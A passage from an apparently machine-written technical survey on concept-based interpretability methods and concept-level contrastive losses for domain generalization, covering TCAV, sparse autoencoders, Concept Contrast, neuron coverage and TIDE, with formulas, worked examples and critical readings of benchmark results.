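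The procedure takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged, but it always returns a direction, even if the "concept" images are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat it, typically 500 times, with different random images, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. The direction may still capture something else that the examples share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the three most similar showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example images. Similarly, if the striped examples are all photographs while the random images include drawings, the direction may partly separate photographs from drawings.

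### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without being told which concepts to look for. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, train one on CLIP's image network, which divides an image into patches and computes a vector $z$ for each. The encoder turns $z$ into a much longer vector of features, $f(z)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $z$ from it:

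$$
f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{T} z), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^{T} f(z)
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ hold the learned weights, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. There are typically 16 or 32 times as many features as entries in $z$. Training minimizes

$$
\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(z)\|_1 ,
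$$

where $\|f(z)\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. (Choi and Lim's formula has the penalty on $z$ itself, which must be a slip, since training the SAE doesn't change $z$.)

Suppose an SAE has learned the three patterns in the table above as its directions. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from a wheel at strength 1, or from a nose and grass at strength 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the wheel and $1.4\lambda$ for the combination, so training favours the wheel. If the image shows a dog on a lawn, the wheel is the wrong explanation. SAEs rely on the assumption that the explanation with fewer active features is usually right.

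SAEs train without labels, but they need many activations, and someone has to work out what their features mean. Choi and Lim use the multimodal model GPT-4o to describe the features. A concept the researcher cares about may not get its own feature.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reserving some units for named concepts and leaving the rest free to learn anything. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where. In a test with facial concepts, the reconstruction error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as high for the background as for the face, while the ratio for a concept-embedding model was about 1.0. The comparison is uneven because only Concept-SAE was trained on masks showing where the concepts were.

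### Checks to run before training

A concept should be detectable in images that weren't used to define it. Researchers can set aside some labelled images and measure how well the concept's score separates those that show the concept from those that don't. Precision and recall are better measures than accuracy for rare concepts, because a detector that never reports the concept would still be right most of the time. The test should be repeated in each domain, because a whisker detector that works on photos may miss whiskers in cartoons. In domain generalization, the final test domain must stay out of this check, but researchers can fit the concept on some training domains and test it on another training domain.

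The concept should also reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three other random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Choi and Lim trained four SAEs, whose scores for predicting concepts had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Both are aggregate results, which can stay the same while the individual features change. If a concept will be used in a loss, it is safer to look for its closest counterpart in a second run, by correlating activations on the same images, and to drop the concept if the best correlation is weak.

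A network can detect a concept without using it. One can test whether the network uses the concept by masking it in the image, or by changing the activation of the feature that detects it and running the rest of the network. An effect on the output shows that the network uses the concept, but not that it should. Park and colleagues found a coherent group of neurons that respond to watermarks. If "dog" predictions depended on this group, the network would be using a real concept as a shortcut.

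Finally, concepts should be separate from one another, which can be impossible to establish from the training data alone. If beaks and feathers always appear together in the training images, a detector that is perfect for one will also look perfect for the other. Finding out which one it detects requires images that show only one of them.

### How well current methods isolate known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this separation on language models. They generated 382,459 training and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, which let them control the concepts exactly, and labelled each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two models,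 Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared the SAEs with linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a given concept.

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated with it best. Probes matched the concepts much better than SAEs did, except when the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.9. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when researchers already know which concepts they want. The SAE features still looked well separated, as most of them predicted only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe's accuracy generally levelled off only once it used about 10 of them.

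The picture changed when they intervened. They set the best feature for a concept to five times its maximum activation and measured, with probes on the model's final layer, how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the side effects:

$$
\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{i \to j}|}
$$

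Here $\Delta_{i \to j}$ is the change in concept $j$ after an intervention on the feature for $i$, and the sum leaves out other values of the same concept. Independence has the same numerator, but its denominator adds up the changes in concept $i$ after interventions on the features for other concepts. The table gives average scores when the correlation between concepts was 0.1. Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and SSAEs train on the differences between pairs of inputs.

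| SAE type | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect, though individually they were smaller. The four concepts have eleven possible values in total, which leaves seven to nine side effects in each sum. With eight of them, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect was about 43% as large as the intended change, and a selectivity of 0.84 means about 15%. Some features were much more selective than average, and the highest selectivity was 1.29.

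The features hardly interacted, since when Mueller and colleagues changed two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. But each feature had side effects that correlation-based tests had not revealed. The study used simple artificial sentences and only four concepts, and it doesn't show how SAEs for images would perform. The side effects are still a reason to run the intervention test, because a contrastive loss that strengthens one concept may change others too.

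### Using SAEs to expose dataset bias

Choi and Lim built ConceptScope to find out which concepts are associated with each class in a labelled image dataset. In ImageNet, for instance, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater, so a network trained on them could learn to recognize the sand rather than the turtle.

ConceptScope first separates the concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. The patches where an SAE feature is active give a rough mask for its concept. Necessity is CLIP's confidence in the class for the whole image, divided by its confidence after the masked region is removed. Sufficiency is its confidence with only that region left, divided by its confidence for the whole image. Choi and Lim average both over the images of the class.

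Suppose CLIP's confidence in "turtle" is 0.30. Without the shell it falls to 0.20, and with only the shell it is 0.27, so the shell's necessity is 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.9. If the confidence is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the beach's necessity is 1.03 and its sufficiency is 0.6. Averaging necessity and sufficiency gives 1.2 for the shell and about 0.82 for the beach. Concepts that score well above the class average become target concepts, and the rest are context concepts. ConceptScope flags a context concept as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. Because this threshold is relative, even a fairly balanced class is likely to have some "biases".

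Choi and Lim tested the SAE features on six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. The SAE reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72. Using a language model to check captions from the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT for each attribute gave a score of 0.58. The SAE had an advantage because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose the best feature and threshold for each attribute. The masks were also better than LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps, but they are still coarse and work less well for small objects.

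ConceptScope also found biases that researchers had planted or already knew about. The test measures what share of the ten images a method ranks highest for a bias show that bias. ConceptScope and two earlier methods scored 100% on Waterbirds, where bird types go with particular backgrounds, and on CelebA, a set of portraits. On the harder NICO++ dataset, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, depending on the strength of the bias, while the best earlier method scored 60% to 67%.

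Choi and Lim then divided ImageNet's validation images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and tested 34 trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. Networks did better with a strong target and a weak bias than the other way round, and the same pattern appeared on ImageNet Sketch. These results support using target concepts to choose positive pairs, though images with weak targets may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a small or partly hidden object.

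### Choosing a source of concepts

None of these papers compares all six sources, so the table below is a judgement based on their costs and failures.

| Source of concepts | Labels available | Domains | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attribute labels | Attribute labels, or a budget for them | Suitable for unseen domains if people can predict which attributes will remain visible | Any size |
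| Language-model list scored by CLIP | Class names only | Known well enough to remove features that will disappear, such as fur in sketches | Large vision-language model |
| Network Dissection | No new labels if Broden covers the concepts | Mostly images similar to Broden's | Convolutional network of any size |
| NeuroCartography | None, but people must name and check the groups | Several training domains, to check that the groups carry over | Small or medium convolutional network |
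| TCAV | About 30 examples per concept | Examples available from each training domain | Any size, with access to activations |
| SAE | None for training, some for checking | Broad or poorly understood, with many unlabelled images | Large general model, such as CLIP |

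## Contrasting groups of neurons: Concept Contrast

Concept Contrast applies a contrastive loss to groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Liu and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2024. They objected to feature alignment because it treats two dogs as different whenever different neurons detect their noses. Concept Contrast adds up the activations of neurons that seem to detect the same thing and compares the totals. Researchers can combine it with most contrastive methods because it changes only the vectors that enter the loss.

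### Building the groups

The method needs a network that already classifies training images reasonably well, so it begins with ordinary ERM training. In one set of experiments this took only 300 steps. It then groups the neurons of the last feature layer:

1. Take one class in one training domain, such as photos of dogs, and keep the images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Record every neuron's output on these images, and mark a neuron as active on an image if its output exceeds a threshold. The threshold sits at the top 1% of neuron outputs.
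3. Drop the neurons that are active on too small a share of the images. The minimum share, λ, is 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%.
4. Divide the remaining neurons into K groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, so that neurons active on the same images tend to end up together. K is 1, 2, 5 or 10.
5. Repeat this for every class and domain. Then merge groups whose Jaccard overlap exceeds 0.8, first across the domains of each class and then across classes.

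The Jaccard overlap of two groups is the number of neurons they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two groups of ten neurons that share nine have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so they merge. If they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, and they stay separate.

If all neurons share one threshold, about 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons are active on an average image. The value of λ then has a large effect, because for a typical class and domain, at most about 40 neurons can be active on half the images, while nearly all of them could be active on 1%. Liu and colleagues got their best accuracy on PACS with λ at 50%. They suggest that lower values include neurons that fire abnormally, while higher values discard useful ones. They also found that a fairly low activation threshold often works better, probably because a high one excludes images that would help show which neurons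 are similar.

Each group supplies one entry of the concept vector. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th group, $z_n$ the output of neuron $n$ and $X_n$ the set of training images on which that neuron is active. The neuron's weight and the group's entry are

$$
w_n = \frac{|X_n|}{\left|\bigcup_{m \in u_i} X_m\right|}, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n \in u_i} w_n z_n .
$$

Liu and colleagues added the weights because a neuron may detect more than one concept. But the formula favours neurons that fire often, whatever the reason. Suppose one neuron is active on 100 images of snouts, and another on the same 100 images plus 300 images of wheels. Together they cover 400 images, so the first neuron gets a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1. The neuron that detects both snouts and wheels therefore counts four times as much as the one that detects only snouts.

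The concept vector $v$ then replaces the representation $z$ in the class-conditional contrastive loss, which gives the concept-level loss $\mathcal{L}_c$.

The method adds no trainable parameters. Fine-tuning slowly changes what neurons detect, so Liu and colleagues typically repeat the grouping only every 1,000 training steps.

### A four-neuron example

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both detect snouts, and neurons 3 and 4 both detect ears. An anchor and its positive have the representations

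$$
z = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad z^+ = (0,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6).
$$

Both images show a snout at strength 0.8 and ears at strength 0.6, but no neuron is active in both. The squared distance between their activation vectors is 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 2, the same as for any two vectors of length 1 at right angles. If the groups are correct and every weight is 1, both images have the concept vector (0.8, 0.6), so the distance between their concept vectors is 0.

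With unequal weights, the concept vectors still differ slightly. If the snout neurons have weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and the ear neurons 0.5 each, the vectors are (0.64, 0.3) and (0.32, 0.3), and the squared distance between them is 0.10.

A wrong grouping can have the opposite of the intended effect. For example, the algorithm might put neuron 1 with neuron 3, and neuron 2 with neuron 4, so that each group mixes snouts with ears. We can then compare the pair above with a second pair: a dog whose ears are hidden, at (1, 0, 0, 0), and a horse with only its ears in the picture, at (0, 0, 1, 0).

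| Pair | Squared distance, single neurons | Correct groups | Wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same snout and ears, different neurons | 2 | 0 | 3.92 |
| Snout only and ears only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The wrong groups nearly double the harmless difference and remove the real one. The dog and the horse are a negative pair, so the loss should push them apart. But the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the difference between the two vectors, which is now zero. The pair therefore produces no push, even though its contribution to the loss is at its highest. Only the cross-entropy loss, which still uses the full representation, can separate the two images.

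### Neurons that fire together

The example assumes correct groups, but the algorithm might never form them, because neurons 1 and 2 fire on different images and the clustering step groups neurons that fire on the same ones. The squared distance between two neurons in this step is the number of images on which exactly one of them is active. For two neurons each active on 50 images, the squared distance is 20 if they share 40 images and 100 if they share none.

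Two snout detectors that usually fire together are therefore likely to join the same group, and the loss then tolerates the occasional image on which only one of them responds. Two detectors that never fire together, such as one for photographed snouts and one for drawn snouts, will probably end up in separate groups. These groups would not be merged, because merging requires them to contain almost the same neurons. A photo and a drawing of a snout would then still count as different, much as they do under feature alignment.

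A small K complicates this, because K-means must assign every remaining neuron to one of the K groups. With K = 1, all the neurons that are often active on photos of dogs form one group, whether they detect snouts or ears, and the "concept" is hardly more specific than "dog in a photo". Liu and colleagues included K = 1 in their search, so higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the groups correspond to parts such as snouts. In their visualizations, some neurons within a group do respond to the same part, but these are selected examples.

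### What the loss leaves free

Between two rounds of grouping, the groups and weights stay the same, so the concept vector is a fixed linear projection of the representation. In the four-neuron example with weights of 1,

$$
v = Wz, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The null space of $W$ is the set of changes to $z$ that leave $v$ unchanged. Here it consists of all vectors of the form $(a, -a, b, -b)$, which move activation between the two snout neurons or between the two ear neurons. The difference between $z$ and $z^+$ is (0.8, −0.8, 0.6, −0.6), which lies in the null space, so it does not affect the loss. Neurons that belong to no group do not affect the loss either. The classifier still depends on all of these entries, so the cross-entropy loss continues to shape them.

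The projection also determines how the loss changes the neurons. The gradient with respect to the representation is

$$
\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_c = W^{T} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}_c ,
$$

so the loss pushes all the neurons of a group in the same direction, in proportion to their weights. If a positive pair needs a stronger "snout" entry, both snout neurons receive a push upwards, including the one that hardly responded. Feature alignment, by contrast, pushes each neuron towards its own value in the other image, which here would raise one snout neuron and lower the other.

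How much freedom remains depends on the number of groups. PACS has seven classes and three training domains, so K = 10 gives at most 210 groups and leaves at least 1,838 of the 2,048 dimensions free. DomainNet has 345 classes and five training domains, so there could be 1,725 groups even with K = 1, and 17,250 with K = 10. Merging reduces these numbers, and neurons outside every group remain free. But with so many classes, the concept vector could be longer than the representation, and the loss might then leave little else free. Condensing a representation into a few concepts therefore suits PACS much better than DomainNet.

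A projection head, which Wei and colleagues list among the main components of contrastive learning, also leaves part of the representation free. But training adjusts an ordinary head at every step, so the head may merge unrelated features if that lowers the loss. Concept Contrast instead bases its projection on groups of neurons, formed from their activation patterns. Gradient descent can't adjust these groups, which prevents one kind of shortcut, but a wrong group stays wrong until the next round of grouping, and possibly after it.

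The experiments can't show which kind of projection is better, because they don't include the feature-alignment loss with an ordinary head on both sides of the pair. SelfReg passes only one side of each pair through an added network. When Kim and colleagues removed this network from a ResNet-18 version of SelfReg, accuracy on PACS fell from 83.05% to 82.84%. The effect is small, but with a head on only one side, the backbone's own output still has to match the head's output. Adding a head to both sides would constrain the backbone much less.

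### Accuracy on DomainBed

Liu and colleagues added Concept Contrast to SelfReg and CondCAD and tested both on four DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50. They selected models using held-out images from the training domains and averaged results over three runs.

| Dataset | SelfReg | SelfReg + Concept Contrast | CondCAD | CondCAD + Concept Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
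| Office-Home | 67.9 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.0 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| DomainNet | 41.5 | 42.6 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| Average | 60.50 | 61.95 | 60.20 | 61.25 |

Concept Contrast does better in all eight comparisons, with an average gain of 1.45 points for SelfReg and 1.05 for CondCAD. SelfReg with Concept Contrast also beats CORAL by 0.95 points and ERM by 2.2. The gain over ERM is modest, but larger than any of the alignment methods achieved on these four datasets.

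The DomainNet result depends on the SelfReg baseline. Kim and colleagues reported 42.8% for SelfReg in their 2021 preprint, 0.2 points higher than SelfReg with Concept Contrast. The two papers report identical SelfReg figures for the other three datasets. Using 42.8% reduces the average gain over SelfReg from 1.45 points to about 1.1, almost the same as the gain over CondCAD. That would weaken Liu and colleagues' suggestion that SelfReg gains more because its representations are more crowded.

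On PACS, most of the gain comes from sketches, where accuracy rises by 3.4 points for SelfReg and 3.5 for CondCAD. Accuracy rises by about 2 points on cartoons and changes by half a point or less on photos and paintings. This fits the argument for the method, since drawings differ most from the photographs the backbone learned its features from.

The results for Terra Incognita are less consistent. With SelfReg, the method adds 5.5 points at camera location 100 and 3.5 at location 38, but almost nothing at location 46. With CondCAD, location 46 gains 5 points and the other three locations lose 0.1 in total. If the method fixed a particular weakness in how networks recognize animals, the same locations should benefit with both. Averages over three runs can easily vary by location, so the average gain on Terra Incognita is less reliable than its size suggests.

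Tuning may also have helped Concept Contrast. Liu and colleagues kept the default settings of the original contrastive methods and searched over K and λ, which meant trying up to 16 combinations that the original methods don't have. They didn't use the test domains for selection, but a wider search can still find a better model.

Concept Contrast adds little computation. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, it added 7.6 seconds to every 1,000 steps of CondCAD training, or about 3.6%. This percentage could be higher on a dataset as large as DomainNet if the grouping step processes every training image.

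### Synthetic images, weight averaging and CLIP

In a second kind of test, the network learns from computer renderings of 3D models in the VisDA-17 dataset and then classifies real photographs from the COCO dataset. Liu and colleagues added Concept Contrast to CSG, a contrastive method for this task. Accuracy rose from 64.05% to 65.86%, and hyperspherical energy on the photographs fell from 0.319 to 0.304, which means the representations became more varied. This test has only one training domain, so the gain can't come from grouping neurons separately for several domains.

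The largest gains appear with SWAD, the weight-averaging method. The SupCon loss alone had added almost nothing to SWAD, but Concept Contrast raised the accuracy of SWAD with SupCon from 88.2% to 89.9% on PACS and from 49.8% to 54.0% on Terra Incognita. These results are also higher than those of SWAD with PCL, by 1.2 points on PACS and 1.8 on Terra Incognita. About half of the improvement on Terra Incognita comes from camera location 38, where accuracy rose from 44.6% to 53.1%, but accuracy rose at all four locations, which makes this better evidence than the separate SelfReg and CondCAD results.

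Liu and colleagues also expected Concept Contrast to help more with a better pretrained backbone, whose neurons should detect concepts more reliably. They tested this with CondCAD on two versions of CLIP:

| Backbone | Linear classifier on frozen CLIP | CondCAD | CondCAD + Concept Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 66.4 |

Concept Contrast improved CondCAD on all four datasets with both backbones, though some gains are smaller than the reported variation between runs. The averages barely support the prediction about better backbones. The average gain over CondCAD is about 1.3 points with CLIP's ResNet-50 but only 0.8 with the stronger ViT-B/32, less than the 1.05 points with the ordinary ResNet-50.

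Liu and colleagues point to a gain of 2 points on DomainNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The larger gain only recovers accuracy that CondCAD had lost. A linear classifier on the frozen CLIP model reaches 47.7%, CondCAD lowers this to 45.5%, and Concept Contrast brings it back up to 47.5%.

### How much of the gain needs labels

Concept Contrast requires no concept labels, but it uses class and domain labels to decide which images to examine together. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of these labels by removing them from the grouping step in an experiment with SelfReg on PACS. They still trained the classifier with class labels.

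| Labels used in grouping | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReg alone | 87.9 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 78.3 | 85.6 |
| None | 90.3 | 77.7 | 96.3 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| Class | 88.3 | 79.8 | 96.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| Domain | 89.7 | 76.7 | 96.8 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Class and domain | 88.1 | 81.1 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 86.9 |

The full method gains 1.3 points over SelfReg, but only 0.2 without labels in the grouping step, so most of the gain depends on annotation. The 0.2-point gain is smaller than the 0.4-point spread that Kim and colleagues report for SelfReg on PACS. Over three runs, it is too small to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps even without annotations.

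Supervised training already needs class labels, so using them here requires no extra labeling. Needing domain labels is a greater limitation because, although the benchmarks supply them, images collected from the web may not divide clearly into domains. Domain labels were slightly more useful than class labels in this test, possibly because a neuron may detect a snout reliably in paintings but not in cartoons, and pooling the two domains would hide the pattern.

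Another possible reason the labelled versions do better is that they have more groups. If Liu and colleagues kept the same range for K, the unlabelled version could divide the 2,048 neurons into at most ten groups. Before merging, domain labels alone allow 30, class labels alone 70, and both together 210. A group that contains a tenth of the active neurons is bound to mix many unrelated features. One could separate the two explanations by grouping the neurons without labels but with K set to about 200.

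The labels may also help by adding class information to the loss. Grouping neurons by class produces entries that respond mainly to dogs or mainly to horses, so matching the concept vectors of two dogs partly duplicates the cross-entropy loss. The ablation can't rule this out, although the good result with domain labels alone suggests that class information isn't the whole explanation.

The results for individual domains vary more than the averages. With domain labels alone, accuracy is 2.7 points lower than SelfReg's on cartoons and 5.1 points higher on sketches. The unlabelled version gains 2.4 points on paintings and loses 1.7 on cartoons. A single domain's result is therefore a poor guide to which version is better.

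### Neuron coverage

Liu and colleagues supplement accuracy with a second measure, neuron coverage, because accuracy can vary considerably between runs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are active on at least one training image:

$$
\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{n : f(x)_n > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{N} .
$$

Here $f(x)_n$ is the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$, $t$ is the activation threshold, $X$ is the training set and $N$ is the number of neurons in the last feature layer. If three of four neurons each exceed the threshold on at least one training image, coverage is 75%. (The paper's formula requires the output to exceed the threshold on all images, which must be a slip.) The threshold has to be the same for all neurons, because if each neuron had its own threshold at the top 1% of its outputs, every neuron would be active on some image and coverage would always be 100%.

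The idea comes from software testing, where code that no test has run may contain undiscovered bugs. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A neuron that stays inactive during training has little influence on the predictions, so training does little to correct its effect on them. If a sketch later activates that neuron, the neuron may push the prediction towards the wrong class.

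Tian and colleagues therefore raise coverage directly. During each pass through the training data, they keep a list of the neurons that have not yet been active and add a reward for increasing those neurons' outputs. They also penalize differences between the gradients for an original image and an altered copy, so that similar images affect the network in similar ways. They cite evidence that removing the inactive neurons instead can worsen performance across domains.

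Rewarding large outputs could also make a neuron respond to background texture or noise, which would raise coverage without improving the classifier. Coverage is therefore better evidence when someone also checks what the newly active neurons detect, as Liu and colleagues did for some neurons. For example, neuron 312 responded to unimportant regions after 300 steps but to birds after 3,000 steps of training with CondCAD and Concept Contrast.

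SelfReg with Concept Contrast reached the highest coverage on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, with every method starting from the same ERM model. A control that assigned neurons to groups at random had clearly lower coverage, so summing arbitrary sets of neurons is not enough to produce the full increase. The shared gradient may explain part of the effect, because it raises or lowers the outputs of all neurons in a group together. If those neurons already tend to respond to the same images, this may turn a weak detector into an active one, whereas a random group would combine unrelated updates.

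Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for the random groups. This is a serious gap, because random groups also relax feature alignment and leave much of the representation free. If they improved accuracy as much as the real groups did, the gain would come from the looser constraint, and finding concepts would be unnecessary. The ablation with unlabelled groups doesn't rule this out, since those groups still depend on which neurons fire together.

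Instead of running that test, Liu and colleagues argue that coverage predicts accuracy, because SelfReg with Concept Contrast ranks first on both measures, SelfReg second and ERM third. But two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and SelfReg's accuracy on PACS is only 0.1 points above ERM's. The accuracy tables omit VLCS, so it can't be included in this comparison.

### Later work on activation coverage

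*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaces the on-or-off measure with one based on the whole distribution of a neuron's activity. Liu, Tian and colleagues object that a threshold discards most of this information. With a threshold, a neuron that has been active once counts as covered, even if a new image activates it at a level that never occurred in training. The doctoral thesis *Unveiling and Learning Generalized Neural Networks through Explainable Methods* (2025) treats Concept Contrast and activation coverage as separate contributions, the first for training networks and the second for examining them.

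The new measure first combines a neuron's output with its influence on the prediction. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities and $u$ the uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. The state of neuron $i$ is

$$
\hat z_i = \sigma\!\left(z_i \cdot \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} .
$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from uniform, and its gradient indicates how much the neuron affects that distance. The function $\sigma$ maps the product to a number between 0 and 1, with α controlling the steepness. If $\kappa_i$ is the probability density of the neuron's states on the training images, the coverage of a state is

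$$
\Phi_i(\hat z_i) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r)}{r} .
$$

A state has full coverage if its density is at least $r$ and zero coverage if it never occurs. A neuron's score is the average coverage over all states from 0 to 1. Suppose $r$ is 1 and the training states are spread evenly over the lower half of this range. The density is 2 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half, so the score is 0.5. If the states are spread evenly over the whole range, the score is 1. The network's score is the average over its neurons.

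One use is detecting images from outside the training distribution, which should produce poorly covered states. When the detector accepted 95% of the normal images on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it mistakenly accepted 40.1% of the foreign ones, 10.6 points fewer than ViM, a strong earlier method. The result depends on careful tuning. With a single layer on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased this error rate from 23.5% to 92.7%.

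The other use is choosing a checkpoint for domain generalization. A training run produces many versions of a network, called checkpoints, and researchers usually keep the one with the highest validation accuracy on the training domains. Liu and colleagues used activation coverage instead and measured how well each criterion predicted accuracy on the unseen domain. The table averages their results for ERM on VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. A rank correlation of 1 means that the criterion ranks the checkpoints in the same order as their accuracy on the unseen domain. The last column gives the accuracy when the checkpoint is chosen using the test images.

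| Backbone | Rank correlation, validation | Rank correlation, coverage | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, coverage | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.77 | 62.47 | 64.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.34 | 68.51 | 70.65 |
| ViT-t16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.19 | 61.73 | 63.46 |
| ViT-b16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.03 | 74.10 | 76.16 |

Coverage has the higher average for all four backbones. The improvement is smallest, at 0.17 points, with ResNet-50, the main backbone in the Concept Contrast experiments. On VLCS with that backbone, validation accuracy is the better criterion, with a rank correlation of 0.31 versus 0.29 for coverage and a final accuracy of 77.70% versus 76.41%. Choosing checkpoints by coverage also helped with two other training methods on PACS with a ResNet-18, raising accuracy by 0.26 points for SelfReg and 0.86 for CORAL.

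Liu and colleagues suspected that the correlations were imperfect partly because the benchmarks have few test domains. They repeated the experiment on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 323 domains, and found that the correlation rose as they included more of the test data.

These experiments provide some evidence that coverage is related to generalization. But they compare checkpoints from one training run, whereas the argument for Concept Contrast compares different training methods. A measure could rank one method's checkpoints correctly and still rank the wrong method higher, especially if that method's loss directly raises coverage. The 2023 measure also differs from the simple count used in the Concept Contrast experiments, so its results can't replace the missing accuracy results for the random groups.

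## Contrasting named object parts: TIDE

TIDE applies a contrastive loss to image regions that show a named part of an object, such as a beak or a snout. Unlike Concept Contrast, which finds unnamed concepts inside the network, TIDE starts with the names, so it also requires the location of each part in every training image. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for single-source domain generalization and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They report an average improvement of about 12 percentage points over the best earlier methods on four benchmarks.

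### Locating the parts

Agarwal and colleagues generate the part annotations automatically, starting from a list of features that GPT-3.5 produces for each class. Their prompt excludes features of the surroundings and features that appear only in some styles. The model listed snout, ears and tail for a dog, and claw, cheek and face for a hammer.

Next, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces one picture per class from a prompt such as "Generate a photo of a dog with its snout, ears and tail". A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, cross-attention layers determine how much each word influences each location in the picture. If location $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and word $w$ has a key vector $k_w$, both of length $d$, the weight is

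$$
a_{i,w} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{w'}/\sqrt{d})} .
$$

The weights for "snout" at all locations form a map of where the snout is.

The last step transfers this map to real images with a method called DIFT. DIFT computes the diffusion model's internal features for the synthetic picture and a real one, and matches locations by cosine similarity. Locations that match the synthetic snout become the real image's snout region. Agarwal and colleagues then convert the result into a concept map $G_x^k$, which is 1 where image $x$ shows concept $k$ and 0 elsewhere.

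Agarwal and colleagues call these maps "ground truth", although no person drew them. The published examples look convincing across photos, paintings and sketches, but the paper doesn't report how well the maps agree with human annotations. Every map for a class also depends on a single synthetic picture, so an error in that picture could affect the maps for all the real ones. The maps may also be wrong when a part is hidden. Even in a photo of a dog from behind, some region will resemble a snout more than the others do, and the paper describes no step that checks whether the part is visible.

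### Keeping the parts a classifier already uses

Some of the listed parts may be irrelevant to the network. To find the relevant ones, Agarwal and colleagues train an ordinary ResNet-18 on the source domain and apply Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which regions raise a class's score. Let $F_x(i,j,l)$ be the output of channel $l$ at location $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, $h_c$ the score for class $c$, and $Z$ the number of locations. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted channels:

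$$
a_l = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial h_c}{\partial F_x(i,j,l)}, \qquad S_x^c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l a_l\, F_x(i,j,l)\Big).
$$

The result, $S_x^c$, is a saliency map. Its overlap with the map for concept $k$ is

$$
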